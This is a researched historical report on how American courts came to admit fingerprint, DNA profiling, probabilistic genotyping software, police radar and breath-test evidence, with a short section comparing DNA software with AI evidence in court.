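In *United States v. Llera Plaza*, on 7 January 2002, Louis Pollak, a judge in the same federal district as the *Mitchell* trial, reached a different result on the same evidence. He ruled that examiners could describe similarities between prints but could not tell the jury that they matched. He found that ACE-V met only the general acceptance factor. Prosecutors asked him to reconsider, and he heard live witnesses in late February. One of them, a former Scotland Yard examiner called by the defence, testified that he trusted the method without reservation. In March, about two months after imposing the restriction, Pollak reversed himself, writing, "I have changed my mind." According to Mnookin, nearly forty judges considered such challenges between 1999 and the autumn of 2003, and all ultimately admitted the evidence.

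*The Achilles' Heel of Fingerprints* (Mnookin, 2004) recounts a very public mistake by the FBI. Three of its experts matched a print on a bag of detonators in Madrid to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI reportedly counted fifteen points of agreement, one more than the Chicago witnesses had found on Jennings's forefinger. Officials called the match "absolutely incontrovertible", and agents took Mayfield into custody. The print belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, and the FBI admitted the error in late May 2004, less than a month after the *Mitchell* appeal.

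The first lasting restriction came from Massachusetts in December 2005, 94 years after *Jennings*. In *Commonwealth v. Patterson*, a police examiner had found four prints on a car, none detailed enough to identify anyone by itself. He treated them as left by one hand at the same time and combined them to identify the defendant. The state's highest court excluded his conclusion because prosecutors had produced no studies of the practice and had not shown that examiners generally accepted it. The court approved ordinary fingerprint identification in the same opinion, so the restriction affected only a small share of cases. It also decided that a method can count as generally accepted even if the community accepting it includes no academic scientists.

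### Was long use enough?

Moenssens and Meagher defend the courts' record, citing the biology of ridge formation and repeated studies. Meagher was not a neutral observer, since he had testified for the FBI in *Mitchell* and *Llera Plaza*. Other defenders argue more simply that police and prosecutors have relied on fingerprints for a century, and that a bad method would have failed in court by now. This argument has some merit, because police have very often matched a print to a stranger and then found other evidence that the stranger was at the scene, and those matches were probably right.

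Mnookin accepts the point about corroboration but thinks it proves less than it seems to. Defendants rarely hired fingerprint experts or cross-examined the prosecution's vigorously, so a hundred years of use had done little to test the technique. Nor did anyone know how often examiners made mistakes. In one 1995 proficiency test, 34 percent of participants made a false identification, while FBI examiners made few or no errors on tests that other examiners called too easy. Simon Cole, who testified for the defence in *Mitchell*, said that examiners had developed a norm of unanimity that discouraged dissent. *Out of the Daubert Fire and into the Fryeing Pan* (Cole 2008) examines the problem with deferring to a field's own view of itself, as Frye states do.

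It is also hard to learn about errors from court results, because a false match usually produces a suspect, and sometimes a conviction, without the examiner finding out that it was wrong. Mayfield was lucky that Spanish police were working on the same print, which exposed the error.

In 2009 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewing forensic science reported that ACE-V was too loosely specified to count as a validated method and that claims of a zero error rate were not plausible. The first large error-rate study followed in 2011, a hundred years after *Jennings*. Bradford Ulery and colleagues, working with the FBI, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, and they had searched a large database for similar-looking prints to make the non-matching pairs difficult. Examiners declared a false match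 in 0.1% of the comparisons between different fingers, and five people made all of those errors. Examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of the comparisons between prints from the same finger, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. The examiners were volunteers who knew they were being tested, so error rates in casework could be higher, although a second examiner's check might catch some mistakes.

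In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) concluded that latent print analysis was valid but had a substantial rate of false matches, probably higher than jurors would expect. Allowing for sampling error, it found that the rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the 2011 data, and as high as 1 in 18 based on a smaller study of examiners in Miami-Dade County.

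These results suggest that the early judges were right to think the method useful but should not have let witnesses present it as certain. Long experience was decent evidence that the method was useful, but almost no evidence that it was certain. The critics were right that nobody had measured the error rate, but later measurements did not give courts much reason to exclude ordinary fingerprint evidence.

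Most judges continued to admit fingerprint evidence. In 2013 the Seventh Circuit dismissed a challenge as a "frontal assault" of a kind that courts had often rejected (quoted in LLRX's *Fingerprint Forensics*, 2017). In 2017, however, a North Carolina appeals court found that a trial judge had wrongly admitted fingerprint testimony, a ruling that Garrett called almost unprecedented in *The Reliable Application of Fingerprint Evidence* (2018).

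### New Jersey reopens the question

French Lee's conviction for two burglaries of a New Jersey restaurant depended heavily on latent prints. His lawyers cited the 2009 and 2016 reports and asked for a hearing on reliability, but the trial judge admitted the evidence without one. On 4 April 2025 a state appeals court ruled that this was a mistake. Bloomberg Law's *NJ Court Questions Century-old Fingerprint Evidence Protocol* (2025) reported that the judges were concerned about recent research and about false matches from database searches, which can turn up similar prints from different people.

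The defence argued to the New Jersey Supreme Court in its *Supplemental Respondent Brief* (2025) that no court in the state had ever examined whether fingerprint evidence was reliable. The state replied that a hearing was neither required nor warranted. On 29 June 2026 the justices unanimously sided with the defence on this point. They appointed a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to decide whether the prints in Lee's case meet the state's current test and whether fingerprint testimony needs new limits or jury instructions. They did not overturn the conviction (Mealey's, *Hearing On Admissibility Of Fingerprint Evidence Ordered By N.J. Supreme Court*, 2026).

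Since earlier challenges, New Jersey had replaced Frye with a Daubert-style test for criminal cases. When the court made that change in 2023, it said older rulings would stand unless the science behind them had changed. The 2009 and 2016 reports helped Lee's lawyers argue that it had. Pease, Strauss and Goff (2026), in *NJ Fingerprint Ruling Shows Forensic Reliability Isn't Static*, expect the decision to encourage challenges to other long-accepted techniques, though their law firm represented the Innocence Project, which had supported Lee's side. Messano's proceedings had not concluded when they wrote in August 2026, 112 years after New Jersey's highest court approved fingerprints in the hatchet case.

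## DNA profiling and the software that interprets it

DNA profiling compares selected stretches of the genetic material in blood, semen, saliva or skin cells with the same stretches from a known person. An American appellate court first approved it three years after the first publication on the method, compared with 31 years for fingerprints. Serious challenges also came much sooner than with fingerprints, and in the early 1990s several state appeals courts kept DNA results out of trials. By about 1997 courts were admitting them routinely. The disputes have since moved to the software that laboratories use to interpret samples containing several people's DNA.

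### From Leicester to 38 states

In 1984 Alec Jeffreys, a geneticist at the University of Leicester, found stretches of DNA in which a short sequence repeats many times. The number of repeats varies widely from person to person. He published the discovery in *Nature* in 1985. *The Science of DNA Identification* (Kaye 2007) describes the test that laboratories built on this discovery. Enzymes cut the DNA into fragments, and an electric field pulls the fragments through a slab of gel. Shorter fragments, which have fewer repeats, travel farther. Each person's DNA produces one or two dark bands at each genetic site, and an analyst checks whether the bands from the crime scene line up with the suspect's.

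English police used DNA profiling in 1986 and 1987 to investigate two murders near Leicester. The test cleared their first suspect, and they then took blood from more than 5,000 men in the surrounding villages to look for the killer. In November 1987 an English court convicted Robert Melias of rape. Berdan (1994), in *The Admissibility of DNA Evidence*, calls this the first conviction in the world on DNA evidence.

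The best-known early American case came from Orlando, Florida, where police suspected Tommie Lee Andrews of attacking women in their homes. The prosecutor had learned about DNA testing from an advertisement in a legal publication. At Andrews's first trial, in 1987, the judge let jurors hear about the DNA match but not how rare the pattern was, and they could not agree on a verdict. The jury at his retrial heard both the match and the statistics, and convicted him. *DNA as Evidence* (1990), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives this account and dates the first American use of DNA in court to 1986, without naming the case. Berdan dates the first use to 1988, the year of the Andrews appeal.

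That appeal concerned an attack in February 1987. Orfinger (1988), in *Tommie Lee Andrews v. State of Florida*, could find no earlier appellate decision on DNA identification. He rejected the Frye test, asked instead whether the evidence was relevant and reasonably reliable, and upheld the conviction. A scientist from Lifecodes, the company that did the DNA test, had put the chance of someone else sharing Andrews's pattern at 1 in 839,914,540. The opinion also gives this as 0.0000012% of the population, but that is about 1 in 83 million. Two of the three prosecution scientists worked for Lifecodes, and the defence called none. Moenssens, the historian of fingerprint law, represented the company as a friend of the court. The case did not depend on DNA alone, because two of Andrews's fingerprints were on the victim's window screen.

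Other early approvals were just as one-sided. Virginia's supreme court upheld a death sentence in 1989 after the defence had failed to find an expert to dispute the DNA evidence. In a Texas case, Kaye reports, the defence's expert was qualified to teach life and earth sciences in public schools. West Virginia's highest court accepted DNA profiling in a case where the test had given no result.

By January 1990, criminal courts in 38 states had admitted DNA evidence, and experts from three companies and the FBI had testified about it in 216 cases, according to *DNA as Evidence*. Only five appellate courts had ruled on it, and four had approved it.

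### The wristwatch in People v. Castro

Joseph Castro was charged with stabbing a neighbour, Vilma Ponce, and her two-year-old daughter to death in the Bronx. He said a small bloodstain on his watch was his own. Lifecodes reported that DNA from the stain matched Ponce's, and that about 1 in 100 million Hispanic people would share the pattern.

The hearing on this evidence lasted twelve weeks. Eric Lander, a mathematician turned biologist, wrote a critical report for the defence. The report troubled Richard Roberts, a prosecution witness who had testified for the state in about half a dozen similar hearings. He proposed that the scientists from both sides meet without the lawyers. They agreed in a joint statement that the data were not reliable enough to show whether the samples matched. They also agreed that Lifecodes had skipped experiments that might have explained some anomalous bands,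 and had made a chance match look rarer than it was.

Dougherty (1991), in *Beyond People v. Castro*, sets out the faults in detail. These were the most serious:

- At one genetic site the watch sample produced five bands and Ponce's blood produced three. Lifecodes dismissed the two extra bands as contamination from something non-human, but could not show that they were.
- The company's own rule allowed a match only if two bands lay within three standard deviations of each other. At two sites the measured gap was larger, and analysts declared a match by eye.
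- When it worked out how rare the pattern was, the company counted people in its database only if their bands fell within two-thirds of a standard deviation. Lander compared this to catching a butterfly in a ten-foot net and then proving how hard that was with a six-inch one.
- A test of whether the blood came from a woman needed a comparison sample from someone of known sex. Lifecodes staff gave conflicting accounts of whose blood they had used.

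In August 1989 Judge Gerald Sheindlin ruled that DNA identification in general passed the Frye test. He still excluded the match because the laboratory, Lifecodes, had not followed accepted procedures, but he allowed the results as evidence that the blood was not Castro's. Castro pleaded guilty later that year, so Lifecodes may well have been right about whose blood it was.

The ruling added an inquiry into whether the laboratory had done the particular test properly, which Frye had not clearly required. Some later courts made proper testing a condition of admission, while others left the question to the jury. Minnesota's supreme court took the stricter approach three months after Castro, when it rejected results from another company, Cellmark. Cellmark had wrongly matched one pair among 44 samples in a proficiency test. The judges also objected that the company had kept its population data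 and methods secret, which prevented outsiders from checking its work, according to the National Research Council.

### Multiplying small numbers

A match means little unless the jury knows how many other people would match. Laboratories estimated this by multiplication. Everyone inherits one version of each genetic site from each parent. If two versions have frequencies *p* and *q*, and people choose partners without regard to which versions they carry, the share of the population carrying that pair is 2*pq*. With *p* at 10% and *q* at 25%, this is 2 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 1 person in 20. If a sample matches at four such sites, multiplying the four frequencies gives 1 in 160,000.

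The multiplication is valid only if having one pair doesn't make a person more likely to have the others. Minnesota judges compared this to predicting how many houses in a neighbourhood have picket fences, blue awnings, two-car garages and French doors. If one builder often put fences and French doors on the same houses, multiplying the separate frequencies would make the combination look rarer than it is.

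Laboratories assumed that each broad racial group was one large population whose members paired off at random. Critics replied that people often marry within smaller ethnic or religious groups, where some versions could be much more common. If each pair in the example were twice as common in the culprit's group, the chance of a coincidental match would rise from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 10,000. Differences of this size existed between the broad groups. In one Minnesota case, each matching band appeared in 3 to 8% of a white database and in 7 to 27% of a Native American one. Jurors could hear far more extreme figures than those in the example, and one critic cited a laboratory report that put the chance of a coincidental match at four sites at 1 in 738 trillion.

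The National Research Council's 1992 report proposed the ceiling principle, a compromise that Lander had devised. Laboratories would use the highest frequency found in any of several populations for each version of the DNA at a site. An interim form of the rule treated no version as rarer than 10%, so the lowest match probability it could give for someone with two different versions at each of four sites was about 1 in 6 million.

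Many population geneticists thought the ceiling principle arbitrary and far too cautious. In court, the need for a compromise also suggested that scientists did not generally accept the usual method. *The New York Times* made matters worse by reporting that the panel wanted courts to stop admitting DNA evidence, an error it corrected the next day.

### The courts divide, then agree

Berdan's survey of appellate rulings shows where the states stood in mid-1994.

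| Position | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Match and statistics both admissible | 27 states |
| Match admissible, statistics not | Arizona, Mississippi, Pennsylvania |
| Neither admissible | California, Delaware, Massachusetts, New Mexico |
| Sent back to see whether scientists accepted more cautious statistics | Florida, Illinois, New Hampshire, District of Columbia |
| No appellate ruling | 13 states |

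Nearly all the courts that excluded DNA evidence accepted the laboratory method and objected to the statistics. Most of them also excluded the match, reasoning that it meant nothing without a statistic. A panel of California's appeals court admitted both the match and the statistics in 1991. After rival articles appeared in *Science* that December, another panel found no general acceptance and excluded both. The first appeals court to approve DNA evidence was in Florida, in 1988. Florida adopted the Frye test in 1993, and in June 1994 one of its appeals courts rejected the usual statistics. The Sixth Circuit heard many of the same criticisms of the FBI's work in 1993, but it treated them as a matter of weight and admitted the evidence.

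The scientific dispute was settled in less time than the legal one had taken to spread. In 1994 Lander and an FBI scientist, Bruce Budowle, declared the dispute "laid to rest" in the title of a *Nature* article, pointing to better laboratory standards and new research on subpopulations. A second National Research Council panel concluded in 1996 that the usual calculation was generally sound and the ceiling principle unnecessary. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on the *Nature* article that year, and in 1997 it ruled that judges no longer needed to hold a Frye hearing. According to Kaye, almost all courts elsewhere came to the same view of the statistics. Kaye also credits the defence challenges with improving laboratory procedures and proficiency testing.

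Statutes had less effect than their wording suggests. By 1994, Indiana, Louisiana, Maryland, Minnesota, Tennessee and Virginia all had laws on admitting DNA evidence. Minnesota's supreme court resisted the state's 1989 statute on population statistics, insisting that rules of evidence were mainly its own responsibility. Legislators then barred the court from making rules that conflicted with the statute, and later proposed amending the state constitution. The court did not give way until April 1994, citing the ceiling method as its reason.

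The next table sets DNA beside fingerprints.

| Milestone | DNA | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | 1985 | 1880 |
| First use | 1986, England; about 1987, US private laboratories; December 1988, FBI | 1891, Argentina; 1902, US |
| First US admission | 1986 or 1987 | By 1911 |
| First US appellate approval | October 1988 | December 1911 |
| First serious later restriction | August 1989, trial court; November 1989, state supreme court | 2005 |
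| Routine admission | About 1997 | About 1930 |

An appellate court approved DNA evidence before the FBI had begun testing samples for court, but courts took about nine more years to admit it routinely. A forecaster who knew in January 1990 that courts in 38 states had admitted it would probably have expected routine admission much sooner. But few of those courts had heard a well-prepared defence, so the count was little guide to how the evidence would stand up to one.

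### Later versions of the test

Laboratories soon switched to the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a small piece of DNA, then copies the copies, until there is enough to analyse. PCR works on much smaller samples, but it can copy contamination too. A California judge excluded an early PCR test because forensic scientists had not generally accepted it, even though scientists in other fields had. Virginia's supreme court approved a PCR test in 1990, and by 1994 courts in five jurisdictions had found PCR results admissible.

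Most laboratories then combined PCR with short tandem repeats, sites where the repeated sequences are shorter and easier to measure. Courts also considered the reliability of this version, and Kaye found them practically unanimous in its favour. They also accepted multiplying frequencies across the new sites. The new version benefited because the argument over population statistics had already ended.

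Mitochondrial DNA also needed separate justification. It survives in old bones and in hairs without roots, but people inherit it only from their mothers, so everyone in the same maternal line normally shares it. Analysts count how often the whole sequence appears in a database because they cannot multiply frequencies across independent sites. A Tennessee jury heard mitochondrial DNA evidence in Paul Ware's 1996 murder trial, and courts in other states later admitted it.

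Courts were more reluctant to accept DNA results from very small samples. When a laboratory copies DNA from only a few cells, some of the person's genetic markers can go undetected and false ones can appear. New York City's laboratory developed its own procedure for such samples, and its own software for mixtures. In *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court ruled that a trial judge should have held a Frye hearing before admitting results from either. The court wanted support from scientists with no professional stake in the methods. Judges in the state had been admitting ordinary DNA results since 1988. How readily courts extended that acceptance to a new method seems to have depended on whether the method introduced a new source of error.

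### Software for mixed samples

Many samples, such as swabs from gun handles, contain DNA from several people. A mixture from three people can show up to six different versions at one site, with no indication of which came from the same person. If someone contributed little DNA, the others' DNA may partly mask it. Probabilistic genotyping software goes through a very large number of possible combinations of DNA types and calculates how well each would explain the laboratory's measurements. The two leading programs in the United States are TrueAllele, from the company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which developers in New Zealand and Australia introduced in 2012.

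The program's result is a likelihood ratio. For a mixture of four people, the calculation is:

likelihood ratio = (probability of these results if the defendant and three unknown people contributed) ÷ (probability of these results if four unknown people contributed)

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the prior odds that the defendant contributed DNA by 1,000, which is different from making those odds 1,000 to 1. If 10,000 other people could equally well have touched the gun, the odds start at 10,000 to 1 against his having contributed. The ratio reduces them to 10 to 1 against, so the chance that he contributed is about 9%. Other evidence could raise or lower that figure.

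People easily mistake a likelihood ratio for the odds that a suspect's DNA is in a sample. In a California gun case, STRmix calculated a ratio of 540 million for Francisco Ortiz from a mixture of five people's DNA. Criminal Legal News wrote that he was 540 million times more likely than not to be one of the five. Testimony in a Colorado murder case, quoted on the STRmix website, avoided this mistake by comparing how probable the DNA results were under competing explanations.

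A Pennsylvania court gave the first appellate approval in *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012). Prosecutors had used DNA from under a murdered dentist's fingernail as evidence against Kevin Foley, a state trooper. Three analyses of the same data gave match figures of 13,000, 23 million and, from TrueAllele, 189 billion. Foley's lawyers argued that outside scientists could not check TrueAllele because its code was secret. The court ruled that scientists can test whether a program works without seeing its code, and upheld the admission of the evidence.

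United States v. Gissantaner shows that a court may admit STRmix results even for a mixture outside the range in which scientific advisers had found such software properly validated. The defendant's supposed share was only about 7% of a three-person mixture. In 2016 the presidential advisers who reviewed fingerprints had found the software properly validated only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. The trial judge excluded the results, considering the evidence that the software worked for smaller shares too thin, but the Sixth Circuit found that evidence sufficient and reversed in 2021.

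On 26 March 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the use of TrueAllele in United States v. Anderson, according to National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026). Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, written by the program's developer, calls it a model ruling. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, where state courts had approved the program fourteen years earlier. A month before the Third Circuit ruled, a Connecticut judge admitted TrueAllele after a hearing, according to *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, a list of rulings from Cybergenetics, the company behind the program.

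Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists more than fifty admissions after a challenge, in 17 states and five federal districts, and nine appeals without a loss. By its developers' count, courts had admitted STRmix after at least 35 admissibility hearings by about 2020. Both counts are of victories and come from the sellers, and they would not include cases in which prosecutors withdrew a result before a judge could rule. Defence lawyers have won some challenges, including one described by Forensic Resources in which a judge excluded STRmix evidence because the mixture was too complex. Exclusions still appear to be uncommon, and they have mostly concerned particular samples or laboratories. Judges continue to hold hearings on the software more than a decade after Foley, so its admission is common but not yet routine everywhere.

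### Source code and validation

Defendants have had more success in getting access to the software than in excluding its results. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence TrueAllele's source code under a protective order, before the trial judge had decided whether the results were admissible. The court reasoned that people make mistakes when they write software and that validation studies might not reveal them. Defence lawyers had earlier made similar requests about breath-testing devices.

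Foley and Pickett reached different conclusions about what an outsider needs to evaluate the software, and both conclusions have merit. Running a program on mixtures of known composition shows how often it goes wrong, which is hard to learn from reading roughly 170,000 lines of code. But tests cover only the conditions testers thought to try. In 2015, officials in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding fault in STRmix had affected the figures in 60 criminal cases. Some defence lawyers now argue that full access to the code is not enough and that courts should require independent software engineers to verify the program.

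The main weakness in the validation evidence is that the developers of both programs wrote or co-wrote much of the research published on them. STRmix's developers also compiled a large study from the work of 31 laboratories. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpret mixtures. Results can also depend on choices people make before the program runs. In the Ortiz case, for example, the analyst told STRmix to assume five contributors.

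Different programs may also produce different results. In the New York murder case against Oral Hillary, STRmix linked him to DNA from under the victim's fingernail, while TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation, and later acquitted him.

### How close is the comparison with AI?

Probabilistic genotyping is probably the closest precedent for AI evidence among the technologies courts have dealt with at length. Jurors cannot check the calculation by hand, and the expert who presents it may not have written the program. Companies keep the code secret and supply much of the evidence that it works. A new version can introduce faults. Accuracy on one kind of sample is weak evidence of accuracy on a harder one, just as a face-matching system tested on clear photographs may do badly on blurred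 video.

DNA software differs from many AI systems in important ways, most of which made it easier to admit. Its programmers wrote explicit rules based on genetics and statistics, whereas many AI systems learn their rules from training data. Reading the code of a trained neural network would therefore reveal much less about why it gave a particular answer, and an order like the one in Pickett would have to cover the training data and the trained model to be as useful. Laboratories can also easily test DNA software on mixtures of DNA from known volunteers. Such testing is much harder for a system that judges, say, whether a witness is lying.

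DNA software also arrived after judges had been accepting DNA evidence for two decades, and it is used to answer one narrow question about a kind of trace they already trusted. An AI program that improves an established forensic test could benefit from a similar history of acceptance. A program that offers an entirely new kind of conclusion would have no such history, and courts might treat it more as they treated DNA evidence in 1989.

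## Police radar and breath testing

Police radar measures how fast a vehicle is moving, and an evidential breath tester estimates how much alcohol is in a driver's blood. Both give a number in the same units as the legal limit, so the reading often decides the case. Police take far too many readings for courts to hear experts on each one. Minnesota alone averages about 19,000 breath tests a year on roughly 220 machines, according to *DataMaster updates* (2025) from the Minnesota Bureau of Criminal Apprehension, which oversees the testing.

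Judges and legislators coped with this volume by deciding once whether a type of device works, then asking prosecutors in each case to show only that the particular device was working properly and its operator was trained. Radar became routine evidence about eleven years after Connecticut police began writing tickets with it, while breath testing took roughly thirty years.

### How the devices work, and where errors come from

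A radar set sends out a radio beam, and a moving vehicle reflects it at a slightly different frequency. This is the Doppler shift, which also makes a siren drop in pitch as it passes. For a vehicle heading straight towards the set:

frequency shift = 2 × vehicle speed × transmitted frequency ÷ speed of light

At 24.15 gigahertz, a common frequency for modern sets, a car doing 60 miles an hour shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by about 4,300 cycles a second. Most errors come from the way officers use the set. If the beam meets the car at an angle, the reading is too low, which favours the driver. A wide beam can catch several vehicles, and the officer has to decide which one produced the reading. A set in a moving patrol car measures how fast it and an oncoming car are approaching each other, then subtracts the patrol car's speed. If it underestimates the patrol car's speed, it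 overstates the other car's.

Breath testers work because alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. American devices traditionally use a ratio of 2,100 to 1, meaning that 2,100 litres of this air hold as much alcohol as one litre of blood. The true ratio varies between people. For a driver whose ratio is 1,800 to 1, a reading of 0.080 grams per 100 millilitres of blood would correspond to a real level of about 0.069. Many states have avoided disputes over the ratio by defining the offence as a concentration of alcohol in the breath itself. Alcohol in the mouth, such as after a burp, can also raise the reading, so police are supposed to watch the driver for 15 or 20 minutes before the test. Technicians check the device against a sample of known concentration, and if they have the wrong value for that sample, every later reading is in doubt.

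### Radar reaches the courts

Connecticut's state police began testing a radar speed meter in 1947, at first for traffic surveys and warnings. They started issuing tickets with it in February 1949. Reported decisions on radar evidence began in 1953, when a Delaware court accepted it.

In New York, Justice Ward of Erie County reversed two convictions. The prosecutors in People v. Offermann (1953) had offered only an officer's reading of the meter needle, with no expert and no printed record. In City of Buffalo v. Beck (1954), the trial judge had taken judicial notice that radar works, and Ward held that it was too early to do so. Campbell's *Evidence of Speed* (1955) reported that some speed-measuring devices had succeeded in court, others had failed, and some that police commonly used were still not enough by themselves to convict a driver.

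New Jersey prosecutors met Ward's objection by calling an engineer. On 2 February 1954, state troopers set up radar on a station wagon beside the New Jersey Turnpike. Two of them tested it by driving past and reporting their speedometer readings. The radar matched one speedometer at 75 miles an hour and showed 86 when the other read 89. That evening it recorded a bus driver named Dantonio at 69 or 70, and the troopers charged him with doing 66 in a 60 zone. An electrical engineer from Johns Hopkins University testified that the radar was accurate to within two miles an hour.

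In *State v. Dantonio* (1955), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a speeding conviction. The court could have simply found the expert testimony in the case sufficient, but it went further and said that prosecutors no longer needed an engineer to testify, only evidence that officers had properly set up and tested the equipment. It noted that the public had known about radar since the war, that almost 500 police departments in 43 states used speed meters, and that nobody had shown the court any writing that disputed the devices' accuracy. The court reasoned that troopers did not need to understand the electronics any more than they needed to understand their speedometers, and that any possible error affected only the weight of the reading.

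*State v. Dantonio* was not a strong test of radar. Dantonio's bus carried a device that recorded its speed and distance, and his own witness said the chart showed 42 miles in 43 minutes. The actual distance was over 46 miles, so if the chart had the time right, he had averaged more than 64 miles an hour. In county court, he objected that the officers' evidence about testing the radar was hearsay. But he first asked in closing arguments whether anyone had recently checked the troopers' speedometers, and the justices thought that was too late.

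Police adopted radar without waiting for the courts. New York City's force began using it about six days before the New Jersey decision in *Dantonio*, and drivers caught that July soon contested the method in *People v. Sachs* (1955), in the New York City Magistrates' Court. In September 1957, the Missouri Attorney General (1957) drew on *Dantonio* to answer a county prosecutor's question about radar because no Missouri appeals court had ruled on it.

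The highest courts of New York and Ohio ruled in 1958 that expert testimony on the general reliability of radar was unnecessary, and by about 1960 this was the usual rule. Courts took judicial notice only of the underlying Doppler principle and still wanted evidence that the individual set was accurate, commonly from a test with a tuning fork that vibrates at the frequency a known speed would produce. Some held that a reading from an untested set was admissible but not enough by itself to convict. Connecticut's supreme court did not take judicial notice of the Doppler principle until 1966, seventeen years after the state's police started writing tickets based on radar.

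### Miami and the laser guns

Moving radar led courts to revisit part of the question of radar's reliability in the 1970s. Wisconsin's supreme court ruled in 1978 that a conviction based on moving radar required proof that the officer was trained, the set was in working order, the location had little interference, and the patrol car's speed had been checked. In 1979 a Miami television station showed a police radar unit clocking a palm tree at 86 miles an hour. That year Alfred Nesbitt, a county judge in Miami, heard extensive expert testimony and excluded readings from the units in use there, finding that nobody had shown they were reliable as police were using them.

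Nesbitt's decision did not bind other courts, and most went on admitting radar evidence. But it helped prompt the federal highway safety agency to have the National Bureau of Standards test police radar sets, and in the early 1980s the agency issued model performance specifications. The International Association of Chiefs of Police then used these specifications to list approved models for police departments to buy. *Dantonio* had not required this form of validation, which came about thirty years after the first radar tickets.

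Laser speed guns needed a separate approval because they work differently from radar. They send out pulses of infrared light, time the reflections to measure the distance to a car, and calculate its speed from how quickly that distance changes. In June 1996 a New Jersey judge, Reginald Stanton, found the evidence for one model inadequate and refused to admit its readings. The state then ran more tests. Three defence lawyers from the earlier proceedings agreed to challenge the new data without pay, and Stanton ordered the state to pay for their experts.

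He approved the gun in 1998, with limits. Prosecutors would need an expert only for readings taken at more than 1,000 feet. Readings taken in heavy rain or falling snow were inadmissible. In every case the state had to show that the officer was properly trained and had made the manufacturer's recommended checks. The approval came about two years after the refusal. Unlike Dantonio's case, it gave later defendants a ruling on the conditions under which the device had been shown to work.

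### Breath testing and the role of legislatures

The physician Emil Bogen published a method of measuring alcohol in breath in 1927. Rolla Harger, a biochemist at Indiana University, turned the idea into a portable instrument in the 1930s and called it the Drunkometer. The driver blew up a balloon, and the operator passed the air through a purple chemical that lost its colour as it reacted with alcohol. Indianapolis police began using the Drunkometer at the end of 1938.

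Within months, Indiana's legislature passed a 1939 statute that treated a blood alcohol level of 0.15% or more as evidence of intoxication and a level below 0.05% as evidence against it. These thresholds gave jurors a way to interpret a chemical test, but they didn't establish that the Drunkometer measured blood alcohol correctly. Courts elsewhere still had to decide that.

In People v. Morse (1949), Michigan's supreme court held that the trial judge should not have admitted a Drunkometer result because scientists did not generally accept the test, as the Frye standard required. But Texas's highest criminal court approved the Drunkometer the following year, and an Illinois appeals court did so in 1951.

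In 1954 Robert Borkenstein of the Indiana State Police introduced the Breathalyzer, which used a light sensor to measure the colour change and left less to the operator's judgement. New York had passed the first implied-consent law a year earlier. Such laws treat anyone who drives as having agreed to a chemical test, and they allow the state to take away the licence of a driver who refuses. Every state eventually adopted one. These laws greatly increased the number of tests and moved many disputes into licence hearings, which have no jury.

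Governments then began approving whole types of device. The federal government published a performance standard for breath testers in 1973 and soon afterwards a list of models that met it. Some states went further and wrote admissibility into statute. Minnesota's 1984 law, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Admission Into Evidence of Results of Approved Breath Tests*, admits a result from an approved instrument without prior expert testimony that the instrument is trustworthy, if a fully trained person ran the test. Minnesota's judges had reached nearly the same position in 1971, so the statute mostly confirmed what they were already doing, unlike the state's later law on DNA statistics, which its supreme court resisted for years.

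Disputes about particular models continued after approval. In 1982 the maker of one Breathalyzer model warned that radio transmissions could disturb its readings. In 1984 New Jersey's supreme court accepted the device as generally reliable but set conditions to guard against such interference.

| Milestone | Police radar | Breath testing |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | Unknown | 1927 |
| First use | 1947, Connecticut; 1949 for tickets | 1938, Indianapolis |
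| First US admission | By 1953 | By 1949 |
| First US appellate approval | 1955 for a state supreme court; lower courts from 1953 | By 1950, Texas |
| Routine admission | About 1960 | About 1970 |
| First serious later restriction | 1978, Wisconsin | 1984, New Jersey |

The dates when each technology became routine are estimates. Courts probably accepted radar faster because judges and the public already trusted it from the war, and because a speeding fine gave drivers little reason to hire an expert. Drivers had more reason to contest a breath test, which could lead to losing their licence or going to jail. Breath tests, unlike radar, also relied on an assumption about human biology that doesn't hold equally for everyone.

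### What prosecutors still have to prove

A recent Minnesota case shows how little the state may have to prove about an individual breath test. A sheriff's deputy arrested Derek Knapp in February 2023 and had to watch him for 15 minutes before the test. For part of that time, the deputy watched Knapp in the back of a squad car through the rear-view mirror and a plexiglass partition. The result was 0.08, exactly the legal limit, and the state revoked Knapp's licence. A trial judge restored it, finding that the state had not proved continuous observation.

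The Minnesota Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Derek Alexander Knapp vs. Commissioner of Public Safety* (2025). It held that the state needed to show only that a certified operator had run the test and that the machine had passed its diagnostic checks. To challenge the result, the driver then had to produce evidence that something had entered his mouth and affected the reading. A driver in a police car has no easy way to get such evidence, and the most likely witness is the officer who should have been watching him.

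The Minnesota Supreme Court took up the case and heard it on 5 January 2026. Its *En Banc Calendar* (2026) framed the question as whether the side offering a breath result must prove a proper observation period. Keller (2026) reports in *Minnesota Supreme Court clarifies rules on breathalyzer test results* that on 12 November 2026 the court issued a ruling that will change how judges decide whether breath results can be used. That ruling is probably in this case, so the two-part showing that the Court of Appeals approved may no longer be enough.

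### The fight over source code

Newer breath testers measure alcohol with infrared light or an electrochemical cell and use software to turn the signal into a result. Defence lawyers began asking to see that software in the mid-2000s, several years before similar requests for DNA analysis software.

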